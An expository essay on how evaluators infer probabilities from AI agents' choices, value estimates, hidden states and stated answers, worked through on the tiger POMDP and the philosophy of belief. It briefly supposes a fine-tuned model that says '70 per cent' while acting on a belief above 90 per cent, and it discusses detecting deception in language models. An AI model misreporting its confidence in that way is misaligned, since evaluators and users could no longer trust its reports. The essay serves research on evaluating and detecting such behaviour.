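# Reading out beliefs from AI agents with different architectures, and comparing the results

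## What a belief readout is

A belief readout is a procedure that takes an AI agent and a question about the world and returns the probability the agent assigns to a particular answer. Evaluators want this number because an action alone rarely shows why an agent took it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may count each question as a burden on the patient, and a developer would fix these two faults differently. Some harmful behaviours are also defined partly by what the agent believes. A false statement is deceptive only if the speaker believes it is false, so *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) names deception as a behaviour that evaluators cannot define or measure without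 presuming beliefs.

Agents differ in what they expose, which makes their beliefs hard to compare in practice. Suppose an evaluator wants to ask four agents the same question, get one number from each, and compare the numbers. The first agent exposes only its choices. The second also exposes numerical estimates of how good each choice would be. The third is a recurrent network, which carries information about its past inputs forward in an internal memory. The fourth is a language model, which can answer "about 70 per cent". If each number comes from a different procedure, a difference between two numbers may come from the agents or only from the procedures.

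### Belief as a probability

Everyday speech often treats belief as all or nothing. Bayesian epistemology, a branch of philosophy, treats it as a matter of degree: someone who is 80% confident of rain has a degree of belief, or credence, of 0.8 in rain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two core norms. Degrees of belief should behave as probabilities, so that over a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities they are never negative and sum to 1. And they should change with evidence in a fixed way: possibilities that the evidence excludes drop to zero, and the rest grow by a common factor until they again sum to 1. Bayes' rule gives the resulting probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

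P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability of H before the evidence arrived (the prior), and P(E | H) is the probability of that evidence if H is true.

Inferring a credence from behaviour requires an assumption about what the agent wants, whether the agent is a person or an artificial system. A person whose credence in a proposition is 0.75 should find $75 an acceptable price for a bet that pays $100 if the proposition is true, and willingness to bet is an old way of measuring belief for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a counterexample, in which a person who hates the anxiety of gambling may refuse even a cheap bet on something they are very sure of.

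In what follows, an agent's belief is the probability it assigns to a possible state of the world. The word implies nothing about consciousness.

### The tiger problem

A readout is easier to judge on a task where we can compute the correct belief. The tiger problem is the standard small example. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) described it without fixing the rewards, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) supplied the numbers that researchers still use. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening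 gives −1. When the agent listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time and on the wrong side otherwise. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

The tiger problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent sees only noisy signs of the true state. A POMDP consists of the possible states, actions and observations, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, and the probability of each observation. The tiger problem has two states, three actions and two observations.

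One sound is weak evidence, so the agent has to use its history, the sequence of its past actions and observations. Instead of storing that history, it can keep a belief state, which holds one probability for each possible state of the world. Kaelbling and colleagues considered a simpler summary, the single most probable state, but rejected it because an agent must also take account of its own uncertainty. The most probable side is the same whether the agent's belief is 0.55 or 0.99, but only the higher belief justifies opening a door. A properly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic for the history, meaning that once an agent has it, no further fact about past actions or observations would add anything about the current state.

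After taking action a and receiving observation o, the agent computes its new belief b′ in each state s′ from its old belief b:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum carries the old belief forward through whatever the action did to the world. The factor in front of it favours the states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Listening does not move the tiger, so in this problem the sum is just the old belief. An agent that starts at 0.5 and hears the tiger on the left arrives at

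0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

and if it hears the tiger on the left again, at

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.970.

Each sound from the left multiplies the odds on "left" by 0.85/0.15, about 5.67, and each sound from the right divides them by the same amount. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so an agent that heard left, right, left should hold the same belief as one that heard left once.

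The values 0.85 and 0.970 are reference posteriors, the probabilities an ideal Bayesian reasoner would hold given the stated evidence. An agent may hold a different probability because of poor training or faulty memory, and a readout is meant to measure the probability the agent holds.

Later calculations with the tiger assume that the agent is making its last decision, which keeps the values exact. With one decision left, an action's value is its expected immediate reward. At a belief of 0.5, opening either door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 and listening is worth −1, so the agent listens only to avoid opening a door. With more decisions to come, an action's value also depends on what the agent will do afterwards. Kaelbling and colleagues found that an agent with two decisions left should never open a door, however sure it is, because opening one resets the tiger and leaves the agent ignorant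 for its final choice. Over a long horizon, an agent that starts out ignorant does best to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. Such an agent's behaviour and value estimates reflect both its belief and its plans.

### What each agent exposes

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions, and it may involve randomness. The evaluator of a choice-only agent sees only the actions its policy produces. If such an agent listens on its last turn, the evaluator can infer at most a range for its belief, and only by assuming that the agent maximises expected payoff.

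A value-based agent learns an approximation of the Q-function and takes the action with the highest Q-value. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) defines the Q-function as the largest expected sum of future rewards that an agent can collect from a given history and next action, with later rewards counting for less. Each Q-value combines beliefs with payoffs, so an evaluator who wants only the belief has to separate the two.

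The recurrent network takes in its inputs one step at a time. At step t it computes a new hidden state, a list of internal numbers, from the previous hidden state, the last action and the latest observation:

hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁; aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The belief update has the same form, with b in place of h. This parallel led Lambrechts and colleagues to look for beliefs inside hidden states, but it does not establish what the numbers in a hidden state represent. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, call the belief interpretation the standard reading and propose another. On their account, the hidden state needs to hold only the part of the belief that the best action depends on. They identify that part with the gradient of the value function, which measures how steeply expected future reward changes as the state changes. Under either interpretation, the hidden state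 contains no labelled probabilities, so an evaluator usually trains a probe, a small separate model that predicts a chosen quantity from the network's internal activations.

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). To produce text, a program draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the input and runs the network again. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) describes how to turn this model into an agent. One program writes the history out as a prompt, the model continues the prompt, and another program extracts an action from the continuation. The whole system is a policy, since it maps histories to probabilities of actions, but those probabilities can depend on how the history is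 worded. The agents that heard "left, right, left" and "left" should both have a belief of 0.85, but their prompts differ, so their actions may differ too.

An agent can fit more than one of these descriptions. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to estimate Q-values, so their agents expose both values and a hidden state. A language model exposes its choices and any numbers it outputs as text, and an evaluator with access to its internals can also read token probabilities or train probes on it.

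### Readout conventions

Several procedures may apply even to one agent, so a reported belief means little until the evaluator explains how they obtained it. A readout convention is the set of five choices that determine a readout: the events asked about, the information given to the agent, the access used, the map from raw output to probabilities, and the averaging. Evaluators can differ on any of these, as the following cases from the tiger problem show. The row on the map uses softmax, a common formula that divides each raw score by a constant called the temperature, exponentiates the results, and rescales them to sum to 1.

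| Component | One evaluator | Another evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events asked about | After one sound from the left, "the tiger is on the left": 0.85 | After the same sound, "the next sound will come from the left": 0.745 |
| Information given | One sound: 0.85 | Two matching sounds: 0.970 |
| Access used | The agent's last action was to listen: between 0.10 and 0.90 | The agent's stated number: 0.85 |
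| Map to probabilities | Scores of 2 and 0, softmax at temperature 1: 0.881 | The same scores at temperature 2: 0.731 |
| Averaging | Answers of 0.60 and 0.99, plain mean: 0.795 | The same answers, mean of the log-odds: 0.924 |

Published work differs along the same lines, and the effects can be large. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the language model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze drawn in text, and trained probes to predict its position from its activations. They took readings just before the model began to reason and just before it acted. They tested the probes on states that were not in the training data, where a state combines the model's position with whether it has picked up a key and whether a locked door is open. The probes' top prediction was the correct cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it, and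 was within one cell 95.5% and 60.8% of the time. The model had the whole maze in its prompt at every decision, so the external evidence was the same at both readings. Two evaluators would therefore report 13.1% and 95.5% for the same model at the same decisions if one measured exact matches after reasoning and the other measured predictions within one cell before it. Okcu and colleagues also asked the model directly, in separate runs, and analysed those answers separately from the probe readings.

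When a model is asked to state probabilities, the evaluator controls the information through the prompt. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses a prompt that contains the evidence and the event but no actions or payoffs, which removes one way for the stakes to influence the answer. The paper also averages five answers per case. Yamin and colleagues ask for the belief and the action in separate contexts, because studies of people have found that stating a belief can alter the choice that follows. Smolin and Wilder give a model 16 different prompts about each case, some asking for probabilities and some for decisions. They then fit a single underlying belief to the responses, treating each response as a noisy measurement.

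The map to probabilities can by itself determine which agent scores better. Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the tiger problem with GPT-4o, 40 episodes per agent. One agent saw only the latest sound. Another was also told to keep a summary of its beliefs in prose. Both agents opened a door on the first turn of every episode, based on a single sound, and both found the safe door in 32 of 40 episodes. But the agent without a summary got a Brier score of 0.325, and the agent with one got 0.500. The Brier score here sums the squared errors of the probabilities over both doors, so lower is better.

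The gap seems to come from how the beliefs were obtained. A belief of 0.85 in the side the sound came from scores 2 × 0.15² = 0.045 when the sound is right and 2 × 0.85² = 1.445 when it is wrong. With 32 right and 8 wrong, the mean is exactly 0.325. A belief of 0.5 always scores 0.500. Chattopadhayay and Halder extracted probabilities from the prose summary by searching it for numbers, and recorded a uniform belief whenever the output was malformed. The 0.500 is therefore probably a default for missing data, because an agent that really held 0.5 would have had no reason to follow the sound. Chattopadhayay and Halder describe the agent without a summary as having no belief, and the 0.85 that fits its score is the reference posterior after one sound.

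Any readout raises two questions that recur throughout this subject: does it measure the agent, and does it measure different agents on the same scale? In the tiger experiment, probably neither number measured the agent, since one matches Bayes' rule applied to the sound and the other matches the extraction rule's default. The answer can be yes to one question and no to the other. A procedure that returned the reference posterior for every agent would put them all on one scale but measure none of them. If an evaluator instead converted two agents' scores with softmax, using a temperature of 1 for one agent and 2 for the other, each number would rise and fall with its own agent's belief, but the larger number need not belong to the more confident agent.

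## Four things that "the agent's belief" can mean

"The agent's belief" can refer to four different probabilities. Yamin and colleagues distinguish three of them. P*(θ | x) is the true probability of a state θ after evidence x, which is the reference posterior if the ideal reasoner knows how the environment works. P_S(θ | x) is the subjective belief, the probability that explains the agent's actions. P_E(θ | x) is the elicited belief, here the number the agent reports when someone asks. The fourth, the encoded belief, comes from work on the insides of networks and is the probability that an observer could work out from the agent's internal state.

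### How they come apart

On the last turn of the tiger problem, an agent that assigns probability b to the tiger being on the left expects a reward of 10b − 100(1 − b) from opening the right door and −1 from listening. Opening is better only if b is above 0.90. After two sounds from the left, the reference posterior is 0.970, so an ideal reasoner opens the right door.

A recurrent network might store both sounds in its hidden state but choose its action using only the latest one. Its encoded belief is 0.970, because anyone could compute that number from the two stored sounds. But the network chooses to listen again, as an agent with a belief of 0.85 would.

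An agent can also act well without encoding anything about what it observes. Suppose the agent hears one sound and then makes one decision. Listening again is the right choice, since one sound supports a belief of only 0.85. A device that always listens does as well as the ideal reasoner, and its behaviour fits any belief between 0.10 and 0.90, yet nothing inside it varies with the sound. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove the related result that an agent can be optimal at every one-step goal while its policy places no useful limit on the probabilities of its actions' outcomes.

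An agent's reports can differ from its beliefs in the other senses. Yamin and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities. Imagine a language model whose developers rewarded it for sounding cautious, so that it answers "70 per cent" to most questions. After two sounds from the left it opens the right door, which makes sense only if its belief is above 90 per cent, but it still says 70 per cent.

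Finally, an agent's encoded, acted-on and reported beliefs can all agree and be wrong. For example, an agent that learned a version of the task where the sounds were correct only 70% of the time arrives at 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.845 after two sounds from the left. It encodes that number, reports it, and listens because of it. A readout that returns 0.845 for this agent is working properly, even though the reference posterior is 0.970.

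### Belief as whatever predicts behaviour

Philosophers disagree about which of these quantities should be called "belief". Interpretationists choose the one that explains actions. Goldstein and Lederman (2025), whose definition Smolin and Wilder quote, hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The system need not be conscious or have any particular internal structure. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces this approach to Donald Davidson, who asked in the 1970s how an interpreter could work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone, and to Daniel Dennett's later work on the "intentional stance". The approach appeals to anyone comparing different architectures because it relies on actions, which recurrent networks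 and language models both produce.

The test may be too easy to pass. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that bizarre enough beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour. He concludes that an interpreter needs a normative standard, an account of what a rational agent ought to believe given its information. The predictions also have to cover more than one situation. The device that always listens looks rational after one sound, but it keeps listening after two, when a rational agent with the same payoffs would open a door.

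Smolin and Wilder guarded against both problems. They required the probability of each decision to rise steadily with the inferred belief, since a flexible enough formula could encode any behaviour in a single number. They also used the inferred belief to predict responses they had held back when inferring it. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of held-back responses in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models scored much lower. On an interpretationist view, then, some language models have beliefs to a greater degree than others.

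A harder problem is that different combinations of belief and desire can produce the same behavior. An agent that listens again after two matching sounds may have a belief of 0.85 and the usual payoffs. Or it may have a belief of 0.970 and assign the tiger a penalty of 1,000 instead of 100, which raises the threshold for opening a door from 0.90 to about 0.989. Chalmers says that theories based on how a state is used often leave indeterminacies, and this is a small example.

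Many economists accept that, because they treat credences as formal constructs derived from choices. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that AI researchers usually mean something more. When researchers say that a model is 75% confident, they support the claim with stated probabilities or answer frequencies, and seldom with a consistent pattern of choices. They also say that confidence gives insight into how the model processes a question. Keeling and Street infer that these researchers mean a real internal state that helps to cause behaviour.

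### Belief as an internal representation

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) looks for such a state inside the network. Paying people according to the accuracy of their forecasts gives them a reason to report honestly, but a language model cannot receive the money and may not want it. However, researchers can inspect and alter every activation in a network, which they cannot do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein also argued that language models do too little for anyone to reconstruct their beliefs from their behaviour. That argument is weaker now, because Smolin and Wilder collected thirteen separate decisions from each model on every case.

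Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a representation belief-like, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. They include it because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Probes can fail this standard on negated sentences. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%. The probes had apparently found some property that accompanies truth in affirmative sentences. Evaluators can easily add negations to a dataset, but they can't reliably label the answers to disputed questions, which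 are often the ones they most want to ask about.

Coherence means that the beliefs fit together. A representation that gives 0.85 to "the tiger is on the left" should give 0.15 to "the tiger is not on the left", and the same 0.85 to any rewording. It should also be consistent on combinations, such as two statements joined by "and". We can check this without knowing which statements are true. We do not know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should sum to 1. However, other properties are coherent too, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's example, "believed by most Westerners". People who accept a statement mostly reject its negation, so a probe that tracked popular opinion could pass a coherence check.

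Uniformity means that one decoding rule works across topics. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found cases where it seems to fail. The direction in a model's activations that separated true statements from false ones was different for affirmative and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity, but they also call the standard pragmatic, because a better decoder might use the right direction for each type of sentence. An agent could therefore fail this standard because the evaluator's probe is too simple, which is a problem when comparing agents.

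Use means that the model relies on the representation, as one relies on a belief, when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether someone who wants to stay dry in the rain should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher then alters the activations so that the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" moves from true towards false. If the model switches from the umbrella to the newspaper, it was probably using the representation. But the expected change depends on the model's goal. A model whose goal was to get the user wet would also rely on the representation, and the same alteration might make it start recommending an umbrella. Yamin and colleagues turn this standard into a formal test that needs only the model's outputs.

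A representation that met all four standards would be encoded and acted on, though the model might never report it. However, the agent that learned from 70% sounds would fail the accuracy standard, because it gets the probabilities wrong even though it reasons correctly from its experience. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, but decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test than accuracy. They hope to establish a method on true beliefs first and then use it to find false ones.

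### Credences without minds

Chalmers argues that we need something like beliefs to explain what AI systems do. A system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may have an earthquake as its goal, so knowing which concepts are active in a network is not enough. Degrees of belief also matter, because many AI systems act on probabilities. To avoid the dispute about whether such systems have minds, he proposes "generalized propositional attitudes", which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat can have them, since it can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70.

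Chalmers groups theories of what a state represents around two principles. Under the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. Under the use principle, it represents whatever the behaviour it drives is directed at. In the network that stores two sounds but acts only on the later one, the record of the earlier sound satisfies only the information principle. Chalmers reports that philosophers increasingly appeal to both principles, which again favours a state that is both encoded and acted on. He is cautious about existing tools, and says it is not obvious how to extend probing from belief-like states to probabilities.

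In a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes language models as having "quasi-beliefs". He defines quasi-belief the way an interpretationist defines belief, but as a stipulation, without claiming that this is what belief really is (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). An evaluator can then say that a model quasi-believes something to degree 0.85 and leave the philosophical question open.

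Chalmers attaches quasi-beliefs to a particular conversation, and there is some evidence that the conversation matters. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning the model had already written. "The model's belief" may therefore be an average over conversations in which the model gives different answers.

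### The sceptical position

The best-known objection, from Murray Shanahan's *Talking about Large Language Models* (2022), is that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence ...". The objection is strongest when a number the model states is taken as its belief. If a prompt describes the tiger problem and the model continues with "85 per cent", the network has computed what text is likely to follow. Given a story about a reckless gambler, it might continue with "99 per cent", and it is hard to see why either number should count as the model's own view about the tiger.

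Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is for with how it works. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and we came to track the truth, at least in some domains, as a by-product. A network might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) goes further and argues that language models meet key conditions in several philosophical theories of representation. I think the evolutionary reply shows only that a text predictor could have beliefs.

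 Whether any particular model has them is a matter for evidence.

Keeling and Street found that evidence inconclusive in 2024. Probes can predict better than chance whether a statement is true, but they could also do this if the activations encoded desires that happened to correlate with truth. Even a belief-like state might only mark statements as true or false, with no degree of confidence. Keeling and Street also argued that even if language models do have credences, the usual methods may not track them, and most published attributions could be false. A model might be well calibrated (80% of the things it calls 80% likely are true) only because it imitates a well-calibrated person, so good calibration cannot show that the probabilities a model states are its own beliefs.

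*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues, more radically, that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with the right intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. If so, "70 per cent" reports nothing, and language models have no reported beliefs. Their encoded and acted-on beliefs would remain, because a program can turn the output into an action whether or not the output means anything.

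Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. This objection matters little to an evaluator who only wants to predict an agent's decisions. It matters more for accusations of deception, since a lie seems to require both a real belief and a real assertion.

### The world and the agent's picture of it

An evaluator who studies an agent's behaviour might recover the environment's true dynamics, meaning the probabilities that govern it, or the agent's own picture of those dynamics, which may be false. Richens and colleagues show how to recover an approximation of the true dynamics from the policy of a sufficiently competent agent, and they define a world model by its closeness to the true probabilities. Their procedure offers the agent a choice between two goals and treats its decision as evidence about which goal is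 actually more achievable, an inference that is sound only if the agent is competent.

The tiger problem shows what this assumption hides. Suppose an evaluator does not know how accurate the sounds are, and tries to infer their accuracy q from what agents do on the last turn. After one sound, the belief in the side it came from should be q, so opening a door pays only if q is above 0.90. After two matching sounds it should be

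q² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

which is above 0.90 only if q is above 0.75. A competent agent, in the real environment where q is 0.85, listens after one sound and opens a door after two. The evaluator concludes that q is between 0.75 and 0.90, which is correct.

An agent that takes q to be 0.80 has beliefs of 0.80 and 0.941 after one and two sounds. It makes the same choices, so the evaluator gets the same range and can't detect the agent's mistake from those choices. An agent that takes q to be 0.70 behaves differently, because it still listens after two sounds. An evaluator who assumes this agent is competent must wrongly conclude that the sounds are at most 75% accurate. An evaluator who already knows the true accuracy can conclude only that the agent is not competent.

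A readout that assumes the agent is competent can never reveal a false belief. To do so, it would have to rule out the true probabilities, but a competent agent's choices are, by definition, good ones under the true probabilities, so these are always among the probabilities that fit its choices.

The evaluator can instead assume that the agent chooses well given its beliefs. From the same calculation, the evaluator then correctly concludes that the agent believes the sounds are at most 75% accurate. This requires knowing the agent's payoffs, since an agent with accurate beliefs and a greater aversion to the tiger would also have listened.

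The difference matters in a test of honesty. If the agent with the 70% picture says that it is 84.5% sure, it is telling the truth about its belief. A readout that assumes competence would put its belief at 97.0% and make an honest mistake look like a lie. Probes can have a milder form of this problem, because researchers often train them on the correct answers. This rewards a probe for recovering the truth even where the agent believes something else.

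The main families of methods estimate different quantities and need different access:

| Method | What it estimates | Access it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian calculation | Reference posterior | The evidence and the true dynamics; no access to the agent |
| Inference from choices, assuming competence | True dynamics of the environment | Choices across many goals |
| Inference from choices, assuming the agent is rational by its own lights | Acted-on belief, often only as a range | Choices, and the agent's payoffs |
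| Inference from value estimates | The belief implied by the agent's values | Q-values and payoffs |
| Probe | Encoded belief | Activations, and usually examples with known answers |
| Probe with intervention | Encoded belief, with evidence of whether the agent uses it | Permission to alter activations |
| Verbalised probability | Reported belief | Text output |
| Sampling frequency | Reported belief, inferred from how answers vary | Many text outputs under fixed sampling settings |
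| Token probability | Reported belief, inferred from the probability of an answer's wording | The model's output probabilities |
| One belief fitted to many responses | Acted-on belief, partly anchored to reports | Text responses to many prompts about each case |

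## Beliefs inferred from choices

The oldest way to measure a belief uses only the agent's choices. In "Truth and Probability", published in 1931, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed inferring a person's degrees of belief from the gambles they would accept. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the idea its standard form in 1954, as a theorem about preferences. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, explains that economists prefer this method to asking agents what they believe because they want the beliefs the agent is ready to act on.

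### Measuring belief with bets

Ramsey's procedure needs three outcomes, A, B and C, which the agent ranks in that order. The evaluator offers a choice between B for certain and a gamble that yields A if some event happens and C if it doesn't. If the agent is indifferent between the two, its belief in the event is

(u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C))

where u is utility, a number for how much the agent values an outcome. Ramsey derived the utilities from choices too. He began with a proposition that the agent does not care about in itself, such as the result of a coin toss. If the agent prefers A to C but does not mind which side of the coin wins A, it must consider the two sides equally likely. Gambles on the coin then fix the utility scale: B lies halfway between A and C if the agent is indifferent between B and a coin toss for A or C.

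With the payoffs of the tiger problem's last turn, Ramsey's formula gives 99/110 = 0.9, the familiar threshold for opening a door.

Savage's theorem concerns preferences among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's conditions, there is exactly one probability function under which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The utility scale is also unique, apart from its zero and unit. To learn which of two events the agent thinks more likely, an evaluator offers the same prize on either event and sees which bet the agent takes. Savage's fourth condition requires the agent to pick the same event whatever the prize.

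### Belief and preference together

The threshold of 0.9 depends on the penalty for meeting the tiger. If the tiger costs c instead of 100, the threshold becomes (c − 1)/(c + 10), so the same action supports different conclusions under different penalties:

| Cost of the tiger | Belief implied by opening the right door | Belief implied by listening | Matching sounds an ideal reasoner needs before opening |
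| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | Above 0.633 | 0.367 to 0.633 | 1 |
| 100 | Above 0.900 | 0.100 to 0.900 | 2 |
| 1,000 | Above 0.989 | 0.011 to 0.989 | 3 |

An evaluator who controls the penalty can vary it to measure an agent's belief. An agent that opens the right door when the penalty is 20 and listens when it is 100 has a belief between 0.633 and 0.900. Raising the penalty in smaller steps narrows the range, and an agent with a belief of 0.85 would switch to listening at a penalty of about 63. This works only if the agent values outcomes in proportion to the numbers the evaluator assigns them. An agent that treats every loss as equally terrible would listen at every penalty, and the evaluator would mistake its indifference to the penalty's size for uncertainty about the tiger.

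### Payoffs that depend on the state

What an agent wants may depend on the fact in question. Economists call this state-dependent utility. Baccelli imagines an expert on a foreign country's politics who believes a certain candidate will win. The expert considers that victory such a disaster that no amount of money would matter to her afterwards, so she has no reason to bet on it. Anyone who inferred her beliefs from her bets would get them wrong.

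A famous case, which Savage discussed in letters with the economist Robert Aumann, allows an exact calculation. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and a decision theorist tries to infer from his bets how likely he thinks the operation is to succeed. In one of Baccelli's versions, Mr Smith gives success and failure a probability of 0.5 each. If his wife lives, he values a sum of money x at x. If she dies, he becomes more cautious and values it at √x.

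Suppose he can bet either on failure or on another event, which has a probability of 0.1 and can happen only if the operation succeeds. With a prize of 100, the bet on the other event is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the bet on failure is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. With a prize of 9, the two bets are worth 0.9 and 1.5. He appears to think failure is less likely than the other event when the prize is large and more likely when it is small, although his beliefs don't change.

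Mr Smith's bets violate Savage's fourth condition, so an evaluator who tried several prizes would at least notice that something was wrong. In other cases, the choices show no violation. Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, and cares twice as much about every payoff when the tiger is there. Expected utility multiplies each payoff by the probability of the state and by how much the agent cares about payoffs in that state, so choices reveal only the product of those two factors. The products here are 1.7 for left and 0.15 for right, or 0.919 and 0.081 after rescaling to sum to 1. The agent will therefore make the same choices as an agent with ordinary payoffs and a belief of 0.919, including opening the right door after a single sound. Varying the penalty does not help, because the agent doubles every penalty when the tiger is on the left.

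Baccelli concludes that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices, such as preferences between hypothetical situations. A language model can answer questions about hypothetical situations, but an evaluator who uses its answers is again relying on what the model reports rather than what it chooses. Some tests of reported beliefs leave the utility function unspecified and check only whether the decisions fit the reported beliefs under at least one utility function. With a reinforcement learning agent, the designer knows which rewards the agent received in training, but the trained agent may not value outcomes in proportion to those rewards.

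### Agents of unknown rationality

All of these calculations assume that the agent chooses rationally given its beliefs and payoffs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly and tries to recover the two parts.

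Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because one can always define a planner that turns the one into the other. They also construct three explanations that fit any policy at all. Applied to an agent that listens after two matching sounds, these are:

- The agent has no preferences, and its planner produces the same actions whatever the reward.
- The agent receives a reward of 1 for exactly the actions it takes, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
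- The agent receives a reward of −1 for those same actions, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The usual scientific preference for simpler explanations does not rule out these three. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. By this measure all three explanations are among the simplest available, since a short program can build each of them from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that an explanation people would find reasonable is longer, because it has to record which mistakes the agent makes and how large each one is. A full account of human bias would have to include, for example, that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They do prove that reversing the sign of the reward and reversing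 the planner to match adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity cannot be used to distinguish what an agent wants from the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result is about rewards, but it also limits belief readouts. They list false beliefs among the causes of irrational behaviour, so in their framework a false belief is part of the planner. If the planner produces the same actions whatever the reward, it may also produce them whatever the agent believes. Watching the agent in more environments does not remove the problem. People can still judge one another's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and show that observation alone cannot supply them. Anyone who infers beliefs from choices therefore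 has to fix both the agent's goal and the quality of its planning, by assumption or by design.

### Recovering a probability from either-or goals

Richens and colleagues set the agent's goal, then use that goal and the agent's policy to infer its world model, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that Armstrong and Mindermann criticise, instead infers the goal from a policy and a world model.

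Their agents are goal-conditioned, meaning that the policy takes a goal and the history as input and returns an action. A goal may require several steps in order and may offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. If the repair is difficult, the robot should look for the engineer, so its choice is evidence of how likely each option is to succeed.

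The theorem assumes that the agent sees the true state and does not randomise. It also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to some depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Here δ is the failure rate, and depth is the number of steps in the goal's longest sequence.

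Suppose an evaluator wants p, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The procedure is as follows.

1. Choose a number of trials, n, and a threshold, k.
2. Give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can start with action a and then, over n trials of action a in state s, reach s′ at most k times. Or it can start with some other action, b, and then reach s′ more than k times over the same n trials.
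3. Record the agent's first action, which commits it to one of the two alternatives.
4. Raise k until the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k". Call the value at which it switches k*.
5. Estimate p as (k* − ½)/n.

After the opening action, the agent cannot influence the number of successes. It has to keep returning to s and taking action a, and each trial succeeds with probability p, so the number of successes in n trials follows a binomial distribution. A perfect agent picks whichever alternative is more likely, so it switches at the median number of successes, which is always close to np.

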